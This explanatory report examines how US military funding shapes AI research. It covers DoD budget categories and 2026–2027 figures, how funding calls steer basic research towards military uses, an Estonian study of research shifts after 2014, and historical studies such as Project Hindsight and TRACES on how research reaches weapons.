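# Dual-use risk in military-funded AI research: how defence research can lead to lethal capability

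## What military funders pay for, and what "dual use" means

Defence ministries have paid for artificial intelligence (AI) research for nearly as long as the field has existed. They fund universities, companies and their own laboratories to work on problems such as recognising objects in images, steering driverless vehicles and predicting how chemical compounds will behave. Much of this work has civilian uses, and university researchers usually publish it. Some of it is later used in weapons. Research with both civilian and military uses is commonly called "dual use", though the phrase has two meanings that people often confuse.

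The United States has the largest defence research budget and publishes the most about it. Since September 2025, its Department of Defense (DoD) has also used the name "Department of War", which the Congressional Research Service (2026), the research arm of Congress, describes as a secondary designation under an executive order. Budget papers for 2027 use the newer name.

### From basic research to fielded systems

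DoD sorts its research money by how close the work is to a usable system. Its research, development, test and evaluation (RDT&E) account has eight numbered categories, and the National Academies' *U.S. Army Futures Command Research Program Realignment* (2022) gives the official definitions of the first seven.

Basic research (6.1) is systematic study of fundamental phenomena "without specific applications towards processes or products in mind". The definition also limits it to fields "related to long-term national security needs", and lists tracking, surveillance, and guidance and control among the things it may eventually improve. So a scientist can spend 6.1 money without planning a weapon, but only in a field already chosen for its relevance to the armed forces.

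Applied research (6.2) addresses a recognised military need. It can include rough laboratory hardware but stops before the design of a particular system. In advanced technology development (6.3), teams combine components into prototypes and test them in field experiments or simulations. If the tests succeed, the technology should be ready for "transition", the handover to a programme that will build or field a system. The later categories involve little research in the ordinary sense. Category 6.4 covers prototypes in realistic operating conditions, 6.5 the engineering that comes before full production, 6.6 test ranges and overheads, and 6.7 upgrades to systems already in service or cleared for production. DoD added 6.8, for software pilot programmes, in its 2021 budget request. It calls 6.1 to 6.3 together its "science and technology" budget, according to the Congressional Research Service's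 *Defense Primer* (2024).

In a hypothetical case, a 6.1 grant pays a university group to study how a neural network can learn to recognise objects from very few pictures. A 6.2 contract pays for a version that copes with blurred infrared images taken from the air. An Army laboratory uses 6.3 money to mount it on a drone and fly it over a test range. A company then builds it into a specific aircraft with 6.4 and 6.5 money, and years later a 6.7 upgrade gives the aircraft a better network. The mathematics may be much the same at every stage.

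Engineers also use the technology readiness level, a scale from 1 to 9 that measures how mature a technology is. NASA devised it in the 1970s and it was formalised in 1989, according to the Department of Defense's *DoD Adopts Standard for Human Readiness Levels* (2025). At level 1, someone has observed and reported the basic principles. At level 4 the components work in a laboratory, at level 7 a prototype works in an operational setting, and at level 9 the finished system has worked on real missions. The scale matches the budget categories only loosely, because those are based on what the money is for. Projects in 6.3 generally sit at levels 4 to 6.

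The amounts below are in billions of dollars and come from the Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026). Fiscal 2027 began on 1 October 2026. "Regular" money comes from the yearly appropriations act. The totals also include money from reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a budget bill by simple majority.

| Stage | 2026 regular, enacted | 2026 total | 2027 regular, requested | 2027 total, requested |
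|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.1 Basic research | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 6.2 Applied research | 7.2 | 7.9 | 6.1 | 6.1 |
| 6.3 Advanced technology development | 12.1 | 17.5 | 16.9 | 17.4 |
| 6.4 Component development and prototypes | 31.9 | 42.4 | 43.5 | 103.8 |
| 6.5 System development and demonstration | 29.9 | 36.5 | 47.1 | 48.3 |
| 6.6 Management support | 10.5 | 12.0 | 13.6 | 13.6 |
| 6.7 Operational system development | 49.9 | 69.0 | 87.1 | 132.8 |
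| 6.8 Software pilot programmes | 1.1 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Golden Dome (homeland missile defence fund) | 0 | 21.1 | 0.4 | 17.5 |
| Total | 144.9 | 210.4 | 218.8 | 343.7 |

Basic and applied research together make up about 5% of the 2026 total and would make up 2.4% of the 2027 one. *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (Widder, Gururaja and Suchman, 2024), a critical study of DoD's funding calls, put their share at just under 10% in 2022. The share is shrinking partly because everything else is growing, but the request also cuts both categories outright. The University of Washington's *More Information on the Administration Budget Request* (2026) puts the cuts at $207 million for basic research and $1.07 billion for applied research, compared with the regular 2026 appropriation. The Army would be hit hardest, with its applied research falling by 40%. Carlton Haelig, an analyst at the Center for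 a New American Security, told Aerospace America that the Air Force and Space Force plans were "an explicit shift and investment towards fielding, not necessarily research and discovery".

This small share can still have considerable influence because early research is cheap. A sum of $2.4 billion pays for a great many doctoral students but would add little to a missile programme.

The right-hand columns show requests, and $124.9 billion of the research request was meant to pass through reconciliation. On 5 December 2026 the White House budget director, Russell Vought, said the administration was no longer considering that route for next year, as Defense Daily's *Vought Says Reconciliation No Longer A Path To Get $1.5 Trillion Defense* reported. He still wants the same overall defence total by "different vehicles". Regular appropriations are late too. The government is running on a stopgap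 law, which Representative Joe Courtney expects Congress to extend into March 2027, according to Defense Daily's *Courtney Sees CR Extending Into March With Defense Increase Over FY '26*. For now the 2026 columns are the better guide to what laboratories receive.

### AI and autonomy

No single budget line covers AI. The largest published figure is $102.5 billion for "next generation technology and autonomy" in the Department of War's *Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026), all of which depended on reconciliation. Very little of it is research. About $53.6 billion would go to drones, including $16.9 billion for unmanned systems, $14.4 billion for defences against drones, and $13.5 billion for setting up supply lines. Another $46 billion would build government-owned computing centres. The item closest to research is $4.5 billion for "collaborative autonomy", software that lets many machines work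 together. That is still more than twice the 6.1 (basic research) request for all sciences.

The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group is at the centre of the drone plan. It replaced Replicator, an earlier effort to field thousands of autonomous systems quickly, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) reports that the group's budget would rise from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion under the Pentagon's request. Senators have been more cautious, and their bill would give the group an additional $3 billion in regular funding, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*.

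Research funding shows nearly the opposite pattern. In 2026 the Army had three budget lines with AI and machine learning in their names, one each in 6.1, 6.2 and 6.3, totalling $68 million. None of them has a request for 2027. The work may have moved under other headings, since budget offices often rename things, but a search by title alone would not find it.

### Who pays, and how much reaches universities

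The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) is the DoD agency for high-risk research and has funded AI since the 1960s. Its budget was about $4.4 billion in 2026, and the 2027 request is $5.0 billion, according to Southern Illinois University's *FY27 Appropriations* (2026). Under that request, DARPA would grow while basic research shrinks elsewhere. Each service also has an office that gives grants to outside scientists: the Army Research Office, the Office of Naval Research and the Air Force Office of Scientific Research. They advertise through solicitations, which are public calls for proposals that describe what the funder wants.

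Other countries have similar bodies on a smaller scale. The European Defence Fund pays for joint projects between companies and institutes in several EU states. Japan's Acquisition, Technology and Logistics Agency has offered grants to universities and firms since 2015. In *The implicated scientist*, Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia (2026) report that Canada plans to raise defence research and development by 85%, with AI as a key sector. They urge fellow AI researchers to turn such money down where they can.

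It is hard to say how much academic AI research the military funds. According to the Congressional Research Service, DoD spent $1.6 billion of its $2.8 billion basic research budget at universities in 2021, and it supplied 53% of federal money for applied university research in electrical and communications engineering. Neither figure separates AI from other research. Figures for single universities give a better sense of the scale. Widder and colleagues report that Carnegie Mellon University, one of the oldest centres of AI, gets 42% of its research funding from DoD. That percentage covers the whole university, and few others depend so heavily on one funder.

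The grants vary widely in size and in how closely they relate to weapons. Inside Higher Ed found a $15 million Air Force award for an AI programme at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, $90 million for an institute of "tactical autonomy" at Howard University, and $88 million for the University of Dayton to further develop the Air Force's autonomous capabilities. The University of South Florida had a $5 million grant for work that included "recognizing legitimate targets", in a project the university advertised as a benefit to society. But Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University, a former naval officer, told the outlet that people who see only the war machine overlook a good deal of health and business research. Totals for "DoD money at universities" therefore include both cancer studies and target recognition.

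Totals for AI contracts need even more care because they can measure different things. Widder and colleagues cite a near tripling of defence spending on AI between 2022 and 2023, while Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia give a sixteenfold rise over the same period, from $269 million to $4.3 billion. The smaller rise is in obligations, the money the government has legally committed to pay. The larger is in potential value, the most a contract could be worth if the government took up every option. A contract might have $5 million obligated and a ceiling of $100 million, so a few very high ceilings can multiply total potential value while laboratories see only a modest increase. Obligations are the safer measure of current activity, while potential value is more useful for judging what DoD is preparing for.

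### Military patrons and the rise of "dual use"

*Computing, research, and war* calls AI research in the United States "mainly a story about military support". DARPA, founded in 1958 as ARPA, funded large AI groups at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon from the 1960s onward, often on loose terms. The terms later tightened, and in 1983 the agency began its Strategic Computing programme, which tied AI research to an autonomous land vehicle for the Army, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots and a battle management system for the Navy.

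How a funder pays for research can matter as much as the topic. In research on human language, DoD moved from long-term, open-ended support to funding built around benchmarks (shared tests on which groups compete for the best score), and Widder and colleagues say that this switch changed the field's culture. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia, following the historian Yarden Katz, argue more broadly that military patrons shaped AI's idea of intelligence as the solving of abstract puzzles. This is harder to establish, because puzzles are also easy to set and mark, which would have attracted computer scientists whoever was paying.

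"Dual use" entered policy as a goal rather than a danger. In the 1980s US officials adopted it as a strategy for expanding military innovation by sharing knowledge and people with civilian industry. The Clinton administration went further in 1993, when it took the word "Defense" out of DARPA's name for three years. It also had the agency run the Technology Reinvestment Project, which shared with companies the cost of technology that could serve both military and civilian markets. The administration hoped that the armed forces would get cheaper and better equipment, and that industry would find new customers as defence budgets fell after the Cold War.

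### Two senses of the term, three kinds of lethal outcome

The trade-law sense of "dual use" is close to that policy. An item is dual use if it has both civil and military uses, and exporting it may require a licence. Thermal cameras are a standard example, since both firefighters and gunners use them. The label does not imply wrongdoing. It also does not cover everything a defence ministry buys. A missile seeker with no civil purpose is a military item, subject to separate and usually stricter rules.

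In research ethics, work is dual use if it can both bring benefit and do serious harm, whether or not the military is involved. For example, a study of how a virus spreads may help both vaccine makers and terrorists, even if a health charity paid for it.

Military-funded AI is often dual use in one of these senses but not clearly in the other. Navigation software that guides both delivery drones and attack drones is dual use in trade law. Whether it is dual use in the ethical sense depends on whether a lawful attack counts as a serious harm, and people who agree on the technical facts disagree about that. A university can therefore truthfully call its project dual use, meaning that civilians will benefit from it, while a critic uses the same term to warn that it could cause serious harm.

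Objections to this research depend on the kind of lethal result it leads to. The most common result is a better conventional weapon. A person still picks the target, and the AI helps the weapon see, navigate or hit. There is a humanitarian case for this. Probasco, in the same Inside Higher Ed article, said she would much rather have "a missile that's better at hitting its intended target" than one that soldiers launch and hope will hit. Critics answer that people also decide more easily to use weapons that are accurate and cheap.

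An autonomous weapon system can, once activated, select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Much of its software may be identical to that in a conventional weapon. But no person decides on the particular target, which raises questions of law and responsibility that improving a weapon's accuracy does not.

The third outcome, a means of mass killing, here covers chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Treaties forbid chemical and biological weapons, so research on them is usually meant to protect against them, and the fear is that someone else will misuse a published method or a released model. Nuclear weapons are an exception. The United States builds them openly, and the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons counts nearly 50 universities that help. So the first two outcomes generally happen because the funder wants them, while the third would mostly happen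 against the funder's stated wishes. The categories can overlap, since cheap drones that choose their own targets could, in large enough numbers, kill on the scale of the third.

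## How funding calls steer basic research towards military uses

Much of the steering towards military uses happens while scientists are applying for basic research (6.1) funding. It affects even those who plan no weapon, and nobody has to order them to work on one. An agency publishes a call, researchers write proposals that fit it, and reviewers score those proposals partly on their value to defence. Officials then draw on the results, and on current interests in the field, when they write the next call.

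### Winning a grant

DoD describes the Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship, run by the Office of Naval Research (ONR), as its flagship basic research award for single investigators. In *Class of 2024 Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship (VBFF) Program*, ONR asked for "blue sky" work that might overturn whole disciplines. It said it would drop any white paper (a short preliminary proposal) that it judged to be applied research, and that it had no interest in near-term tactical improvements.

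The programme's objectives also include laying the foundation for "future revolutionary new capabilities for DoD" and training students for the defence workforce. Applicants invited to submit a full proposal had to include a passage headed "Future DoD Relevance". Reviewers then judged scientific merit, the investigator's record, the work's potential relationship to DoD's mission, and cost. University academics sat on the review panels, but only government staff could choose the winners. ONR gave no weights for the four criteria, so an outsider cannot tell how often relevance decided between closely matched proposals.

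A funding call's choice of topics probably steers mathematicians more than the relevance passage, which they may treat as little more than a formality. Under "Networks and Artificial Intelligence", ONR wanted mathematics that could predict how large networks of autonomous machines behave when they learn and make decisions together under adversarial conditions. The resulting theorems would apply to drone swarms even if a mathematician had worked on them for years without thinking about drones.

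Vannevar Bush Fellows attend a yearly review, meet researchers from the services' own laboratories, and may be invited to join DoD advisory boards. ONR does not ask them for software or prototypes, so DoD receives new knowledge and a group of experts who understand its problems and will answer its calls. For the class of 2024, DoD chose 11 fellows and committed up to $33 million, according to the Department of Defense's *DOD Announces 2024 Vannevar Bush Fellows to Pursue Breakthrough Research*.

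Some of the steering happens before a proposal is written. *Research Interests of the Air Force Office of Scientific Research*, the 2026 call for Air Force basic research, names a programme officer for each topic and repeatedly urges applicants to make contact before writing a full proposal. For work on energetic solids, it recommends preparing a short summary of the scientific question and the likely cost. A researcher who gets a discouraging reply will probably change the idea or take it elsewhere, and neither decision appears in any public database. Most awards last three years and typically pay $100,000 to $300,000 a year, from a pool of about $200 million.

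Political priorities are now a formal part of the process as well. AFOSR closed its previous call on 23 March 2026 because Executive Order 14332, on oversight of federal grants, required a new review. Anyone who had applied since 18 March had to resubmit, according to the official notice in HigherGov's *Research Interests of the Air Force Office of Scientific Research* (2025). In the replacement call, AFOSR says it defined its topics to advance the priorities of the administration and the agency. It still expects to fund only fundamental research, meaning work whose results scientists ordinarily publish.

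DARPA puts more emphasis on military use, and its calls extend beyond basic research. In *Information Processing Techniques Office Office-Wide* (2026), a call for work on AI and computing, DARPA screens abstracts for originality, "depth of mission understanding" and "operational realism", and rejects generic text that lacks "mission-specific synthesis". It then judges full proposals on four criteria, ranking relevance to its mission second, after scientific merit and ahead of software quality and cost. DARPA uses the same relevance test in another 2026 call, and in an earlier call it judged first-round summaries on their contribution and relevance to its mission, subject to available funds.

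The agencies also recruit researchers early in their careers. NJIT's *Young Faculty Award (YFA) 2026*, a university notice about a DARPA scheme, describes grants of up to $1 million over three years for junior academics, particularly those whom DARPA has never funded. One stated aim is to expose them to DoD's needs. The Navy's equivalent drew nearly 330 applicants for 2026, according to ONR's *2026 Young Investigators*, whose full title presents the winners as "Tackling Warfighter Challenges". New professors who need a first large grant have strong reasons to learn to describe their research in such terms.

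### Reading 7,187 calls

The most detailed study of the calls themselves, by Widder and colleagues, began with 46,175 federal calls from the government's public grants website, issued between late 2007 and late 2023. They kept the 9,292 from DoD, then narrowed these to the 7,187 in PDF format. The files they discarded were mostly templates, budgets and instructions.

They used three tools to help them decide what to read. They searched a database by keyword, date and agency. A clustering program grouped titles that differed by only a few characters, which identified programmes that DoD reissues every year or so. They also fitted a topic model, which sorts text into themes according to which words tend to occur together, and chose 40 themes. They based their argument on what they read. They call the results indicative and do not estimate what share of the calls contains military language.

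"Basic Research, Lethal Effects: Military AI Research Funding as Enlistment" argues that funding calls labelled "basic research" still direct scientists towards war. The Army Research Office invited historically black colleges to propose basic research on lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The office added that the technology "could be used" for sensing over a battlefield, for instance to support artillery targeting. Another call sought basic research for an "Internet of Battlefield Things", a military version of the networks that link everyday devices. The network was meant to work faster than human operations and help military equipment survive.

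The battlefield network call is the stronger example. The artillery remark is an illustration, and a lidar group might do identical work for a forestry service. Applicants to the network call could also seek applied research money through an "Enhanced Program", so one document covered both the science and the first step towards using it.

In other funding calls, Widder and colleagues found it hard to tell basic from applied research. The Navy offered funding for both in a single call for AI, whose topics included training environments that test "warfighter skill". The Air Force Research Laboratory's munitions directorate wanted algorithms that learn from synthetic images to recognise real targets, and automatic transfer of target information from sensors to weapons. The Army Corps of Engineers asked for better sensors so that drone swarms could monitor human movement. The military purpose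 of these requests would be clear to applicants.

### "One small problem"

Widder and colleagues followed three programmes to see how calls change over time: the Multidisciplinary University Research Initiative (MURI), which pays university teams to work on topics that DoD chooses each year; the Minerva Research Initiative, which covers social science; and the Vannevar Bush fellowship. DoD classes all three as basic research, and the director of its Basic Research Office listed them first in a presentation on funding for university laboratories.

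The same argument recurs in the funding calls and has been called the "one small problem" caveat. An official praises a method, points out a limitation, and asks for research to remove it. In a 2011 MURI call, the limitation was that game theory describes "emotionless geniuses" better than ordinary people. In 2015 it was that game theory assumes a stable world. A 2021 call cited the "dramatic success" of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) at chess and Go, but expressed doubt that it would work on practical problems.

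Each complaint is reasonable, and scientists justify most papers in much the same way. The funder influences the research by choosing which limitation to address. A hospital and an army might both want a method that copes with unexpected events, but only the army is likely to specify an enemy who causes them deliberately.

Officials also used animals as evidence that a capability was achievable. A 2009 MURI call cited primates' ability to take in a wide scene while seeing its important parts in detail, and a 2019 call contrasted the "efficient learning" of octopuses with brute-force machine learning. Widder and colleagues object that abilities found in animals may not transfer to computers.

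They speak of "mutual enlistment" because university research also influences the funding calls. Control theory was prominent in the MURI calls of the late 2000s, big data and network science took over around 2012, and AI followed. Particular techniques entered the calls after becoming popular in universities. The evidence that the calls respond quickly is uneven, though. A 2024 call concentrated on generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces fake data and another tries to detect it, a technique invented ten years earlier. They also treat as significant a Minerva call in which "belief formation" became "belief propagation", the name of an algorithm. In a social science programme, that phrase could simply mean the spread of beliefs.

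By 2024 AI had spread into the fellowship's topics on materials and neuroscience. In 2016 the neuroscience topic dealt largely with soldiers' mental resilience and brain-machine interfaces to help them recover from injury. Widder and colleagues report that the later interfaces were meant to connect "warfighters" with AI instead. The amended 2024 call only partly supports this. ONR refers to "humans and future AI agents", and the same sentence still mentions helping warfighters recover from brain injury. Widder and colleagues may have quoted a different version, but in this one the change of purpose is smaller than they suggest.

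The calls' attitude changed most sharply towards deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers. In 2017 and 2018 officials complained of its "crippling fragility" and suggested that it needed too much data to be used for controlling military systems. Several calls barred applicants from using it. From about 2020 the calls became more favourable. One MURI call cited "the success of autonomous cars on US roads" to support its case for machine learning, although those cars were still in limited trials. It also acknowledged that tiny disturbances could defeat deep learning. Another, from 2021, predicted without citing a source that autonomous systems would carry out many cyber tasks within ten years.

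Widder and colleagues interpret this as faith in AI that went beyond the military evidence, and the remark about cars supports them. But deep learning also improved a great deal in those years, and officials who had simply noticed this would have written similar calls. Telling the two explanations apart would require knowing which results the officials had seen. Without that evidence, the last step in the mechanism, in which each call builds on earlier results, is also weaker. The wording of successive calls is consistent with it, but the study does not trace any single project's findings into a later call.

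### What DARPA asked for

To study battlefield uses, Widder and colleagues searched DARPA's funding calls for the term "AI" and got 101 results, dated March 2010 to June 2023. They discuss a selection of calls that mention both an expected battlefield use and AI or machine learning.

The oldest call, Mind's Eye (2010), was for a "smart camera" that an unmanned ground vehicle could carry. The camera would recognise actions, such as a vehicle approaching a checkpoint or a person leaving a building, after seeing only a few labelled examples. Over time it would learn what was normal in a place and send text alerts about anything unusual. DARPA also wanted it to infer what it could not see. If a man carried a box into a building and came out without it, the camera should conclude that the box was still inside. It should also predict actions. One diagram showed a boy walking up to a soldier with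 an object that he was expected to hand over. The paper points out that in a real conflict a soldier might shoot the boy.

Twelve years later DARPA still wanted much the same ability, now with a human analyst working alongside the machine. Its 2022 call covered "pattern of life" analysis, the study of people's routines. Other calls dealt with cooperation between soldiers and software. In one from 2020, DARPA asked researchers to estimate a person's emotional state from a head-mounted camera that does not film the wearer's face. In 2021 it sought machine learning that would let vehicles, ships and drone swarms respond to events their designers had not foreseen.

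In February 2019, DARPA's Strategic Technology Office used the bluntest language, seeking technologies that offered "increased lethality in an era of eroding dominance". It defined lethality as the ability to produce a desired effect at will, whichever systems produced it. Its "Mosaic Warfare" plan would spread the steps of an attack, from finding a target to assessing the damage, across many crewed and uncrewed platforms. The following month, a different DARPA office and the National Science Foundation, a civilian agency, jointly called for energy-efficient hardware that learns from a continuous stream of new data. That project is dual use in the trade-law sense, and an applicant could easily have seen it as ordinary chip research.

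The lethality call's military purpose was obvious, so it is poor evidence that DoD draws in researchers who do not realise what they are joining. However, it helps explain the basic research calls. Officials in both settings worried about machines that need too many examples or fail in unfamiliar conditions, and a university group that solves either problem removes an obstacle for the weapons programmes.

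### Hopes, awards and a missing comparison

Funding calls show what officials hoped to buy, but not who applied, what DoD funded, or whether anything worked. Widder and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that a study of awards would deepen their own. They are also open about their sympathies, and one of them, Sireesh Gururaja, discloses that military money partly supports his work. They selected which calls to read closely, and chose the DARPA calls for their battlefield content, so their examples show that steering language exists in basic research programmes but not how common it is.

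The study also lacks a civilian comparison. Health and energy agencies also steer scientists and follow trends in AI. The original collection of 46,175 calls included tens of thousands from outside DoD, but the study excluded them at the start. Comparing the two groups would have shown how much of the "one small problem" pattern is specific to the military rather than common to funding calls in general.

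There is still a good argument for studying calls. *One Bad NOFO?* (2025), a study of federal grants in general, used notices of funding opportunity (NOFOs) to find AI-related grants that would have been missed in spending records, which are often unclear or incomplete. It identified 407 awards that fund AI or encourage recipients to use it. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have matched DoD's AI calls to the awards that followed.

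### Estonia after 2014

Gao and Ding (2026), in *Shifting Research Funding Priorities under Geopolitical Pressure*, examined records of 17,952 funded projects from 2000 to 2019 in Estonia, a NATO member that borders Russia. They looked at whether the projects' content changed after war began in the Donbas region of eastern Ukraine in 2014. The records cover national, European, institutional and private funding, so the study concerns the whole country's research rather than a defence ministry's. It uses "dual use" in roughly the trade-law sense, widened to include technology for responding to crises.

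Gao and Ding measured the language of each project. They collected 5,449 abstracts about war, crises and related technologies, and paired each with an ordinary abstract from the same field and year. Then they converted every text into a vector, a list of numbers recording how often each word or two-word phrase appears, with extra weight for rarer terms. Subtracting the average ordinary vector from the average war-and-crisis vector gives a direction, **d**. A project with vector **g** gets the score

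s = (**g** · **d**) / (|**g**| |**d**|)

which is higher when its wording leans towards the war-and-crisis abstracts. They repeated this with separate directions for explicit talk of war, for dual-use technology, and for eight fields such as energy and computer science.

They then fitted a line to the yearly averages and let it both jump and change slope in 2014:

y = α + β₁(t − 2000) + β₂Post + β₃max(t − 2014, 0) + ε

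t is the year, Post is 1 from 2014 onwards and 0 before, and ε is the error. β₂ measures the jump and β₃ the change in slope.

The dual-use slope rose by 0.0003 a year (p = 0.046), and the slope for each project's strongest field rose by 0.0014 (p < 0.001). Explicit war language did not increase, and its slope fell by 0.0003 a year (p = 0.07). Computer science had the largest gain of the eight fields, from an average of 0.0072 before 2014 to 0.0091 afterwards. When Gao and Ding gave larger projects more weight, the dual-use score jumped by 0.0031 in 2014 and its slope then barely changed, which suggests that larger projects shifted towards dual-use research first.

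The changes are small. The extra dual-use slope adds 0.0015 over five years, about one standard deviation of the yearly averages. The regressions use only 20 yearly observations from one country, without comparing it to a similar country further from Russia. Horizon 2020, the European Union's research programme, also started in 2014 and could have changed the mix of projects on its own.

Gao and Ding also report that the number of conflict events in one year perfectly predicted the ranking of the next year's dual-use scores. That finding deserves little weight because it rests on five pairs of years and is the only one of 32 such correlations that passes the usual 5% threshold. Their event count also rises from 184 in 2017 to 13,157 in 2018, largely because they switched to a more detailed database. They describe their results as associations, not causes, and note that the records exclude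 classified defence research.

Estonian projects moved towards dual-use topics while explicit war language stayed flat or declined. This result is weak, but it suggests that searches for military vocabulary can miss such shifts. A funder, or an applicant guessing what a funder wants, can change the subject of research without mentioning war.

Economists have used award data on defence research, but rarely to test whether a funding call changes what scientists choose to study. Gao and Ding cite 2025 papers by Howell and colleagues and by Moretti and colleagues, and describe this literature as focusing on the outputs and direct effects of funding, such as the knowledge that spills over to private firms. A direct test could start by comparing the papers that the 11 Vannevar Bush fellows of 2024 wrote before and after the award with those of applicants who narrowly missed out. Researchers would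 need the list of unsuccessful applicants, which DoD holds, and ONR treats those applicants' proposals as confidential.

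## How often, and by what routes, research results reach weapons

Before a research result becomes part of a weapon, someone in a weapons programme has to learn about it, adapt it and pay for the much larger job of making it work in the field. The result can reach the programme through published papers, code and datasets, the people who did the research, new companies, or a formal transition to a military programme. It often takes several of these routes at once, which is one reason nobody has a reliable figure for how often research results reach weapons.

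### What each route carries

A competent group, including one working for another country's armed forces, can often rebuild a published technique from its description. But a paper on recognising objects from a few pictures will probably contain nothing about a missile's camera, smoke, decoys or the small processor on board. A weapons team still has to collect images from its own sensors, retrain the network, shrink it to fit the hardware, connect it to the guidance system and test the complete system.

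Published code shortens the work of adapting research for weapons. A published model trained on millions of ordinary images may need only some further training on military ones. Datasets transfer less easily, since a network trained on labelled street photographs learns little about how vehicles under camouflage netting look from the air. Anyone can download published models and datasets, usually without leaving a record that an outsider could trace.

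People pass on what papers leave out, such as which approaches failed and why. The best figures on the role of personal contact come from *Project Hindsight* (1969), a DoD study by the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering. It traced 20 weapon systems back to the research behind them and recorded how each idea reached its next user. For work classed as research, 53% of ideas spread through publications and 45% through personal contact. Personal contact accounted for 79% of ideas in design work and 77% in manufacturing methods. Seminars and symposia accounted for very few, although many useful contacts may have begun at one.

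The study also found that the 23 universities that did most of DoD's academic research awarded 25% of American doctorates but had trained 50% of the PhD holders who made important contributions to the weapons. Military grants may have drawn students towards defence work, but these universities were probably also among the strongest in engineering, so some of the gap would have existed anyway. New graduates still lack the classified requirements and military data, which a defence employer can supply.

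A company can bring together the people, the published methods and the money. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia give the example of Helsing, a German start-up that makes AI-enabled attack drones. Its chief scientist was a co-managing director at Facebook AI Research, and its researchers have co-authored papers at major AI conferences. Such a firm still needs an airframe, a warhead and a government willing to buy.

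Companies can also license patents. *FedInvent DOD 2025 Analysis* counted 1,820 patents granted in 2025 for DoD-funded work. American universities can usually own what they invent with federal money, but the government keeps a free licence to use it. A patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention, but it does not supply the practical knowledge needed to make the invention work.

Formal transition passes on the most: a prototype, test data, and sometimes the research team. Much work still remains, however. Hindsight put the median cost of a research advance at $45,000, and estimated that taking it from a first demonstration to readiness for use cost about 15 times as much. The investigators treated both figures as rough.

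Research also continues after the handover. About 60% of the advances traced in the Minuteman II missile, and 41% of those in the Lance missile, came after development had started. Officials approved Lance, the Bullpup missile and the C-141 transport aircraft after being assured that the necessary science was already available, but the study found that those assurances were wrong. Systems that skipped a preparatory stage typically entered engineering with three times as many unsolved problems as those that went through one.

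Each of these routes requires a decision to build something. In 1984 the arms control scholar Milton Leitenberg wrote case studies of anti-satellite weapons, weather modification, missiles with several separately aimed warheads, and biological weapons research. According to a summary by the Federation of American Scientists, he argued that military research does not cause arms races, because governments first decide to have weapons and then direct research towards them. If he is right, the published result matters less than the political decision. But a government that has decided to build a weapon still needs research results, and it can use ones that scientists produced for other reasons.

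### Project Hindsight: 710 events behind 20 systems

In 1965 DoD began Hindsight, a review of its own research spending, partly to test the claim that NASA and the National Science Foundation (NSF) already produced most of the knowledge it needed. That claim threatened the department's research budget.

Teams of military and civilian DoD specialists worked with the engineers who had developed each system to identify any science or technology that its predecessor had not used. They asked the engineers where each item had come from, then followed up each person or document named until they reached the originator. They called each step an "event", meaning a new idea and the work that first tested it.

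The investigators started from weapons because scientists, particularly those doing the most basic work, seldom knew all the uses others had made of their results. This is a problem for any policy that relies on researchers to predict how their work will be used.

The 20 systems included the Polaris and Minuteman missiles, two torpedoes, two sea mines, a howitzer, a night-vision scope and a navigation satellite. Teams had about three months for each system and found 710 events in all. They thought a more thorough search might have found two or three times as many. They did not count events from before 1945.

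About 91% of the 710 events were technology and 9% were science. Only two (0.3%) came from undirected science, which the study defined as research outside any larger programme coordinated by an agency with a practical mission. This category is narrower than basic research (6.1), since a 6.1 grant can belong to such a programme. The investigators devised their own categories because they had found DoD's budget categories inadequate for sorting research.

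Most events had a military purpose from the start. About 61% were aimed at the needs of a specific system, and another 27% at a recognised need shared by a class of weapons. DoD had paid directly for about 85% of the events, and defence companies had financed others themselves, bringing the total to 94%. DoD had provided only about 60% of national spending on this kind of research between 1945 and 1963.

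The report took the difference as evidence that other funders would not have produced what DoD needed. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because much of the civilian money arrived only in the late 1950s, too late to affect many of these systems. The investigators also started with DoD's contractors and followed their contacts, which may have made outside contributions harder to find.

Hindsight found only two cases in which recent science had given engineers a fundamentally new way of doing something: the transistor and related solid-state devices, and the thermal battery. More often, scientists explained a process that engineers were already using, which helped the engineers improve it. Engineers also relied heavily on much older science, such as Ohm's law and Newton's laws, which they took from textbooks and handbooks. Many of the most-used texts were at least 15 years old.

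*Project Hindsight*, Sherwin and Isenson's summary in *Science*, concluded that better performance came largely from many innovations working together, only 10% of which had existed when engineers designed the earlier system. The final report describes systems that combined 100, 200 or 300 advances, each fairly insignificant alone, so the typical contributor supplied only a small part of a weapon. The investigators believed that over 80% of the events had found three or more uses outside the 20 systems studied.

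### TRACES and the length of the look-back

Scientists who depended on grants for basic research had good reason to dislike these results. NSF commissioned its own study, *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968), which traced five civilian innovations to their origins: magnetic ferrites, the video tape recorder, oral contraceptives, the electron microscope and matrix isolation, a laboratory technique for trapping reactive molecules to study them.

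TRACES had no fixed starting date, and some of its histories go back to the 1850s. About 70% of the events in these histories were "non-mission" research, which scientists did for the sake of knowledge without special regard for its application.

The history of ferrites, a class of magnetic material, begins with crystal chemistry in 1895 and runs through work on telecommunications, ceramics and magnetism, with the most activity in the 1930s. It ends in the early 1950s, when manufacturers put ferrites into computer memories. A study that looked back only to 1945, as Hindsight did, would have missed nearly all of this history and found mainly the final engineering.

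Hindsight's own data support this. Research directed at a problem took about nine years to appear in a system, while some undirected research took 20 years or more. Development of the Bullpup missile began in 1954 and of the Hound Dog missile in 1956. A study that looks back only to 1945 covers about a decade of science before them, so it would miss most undirected research even if that research had been essential.

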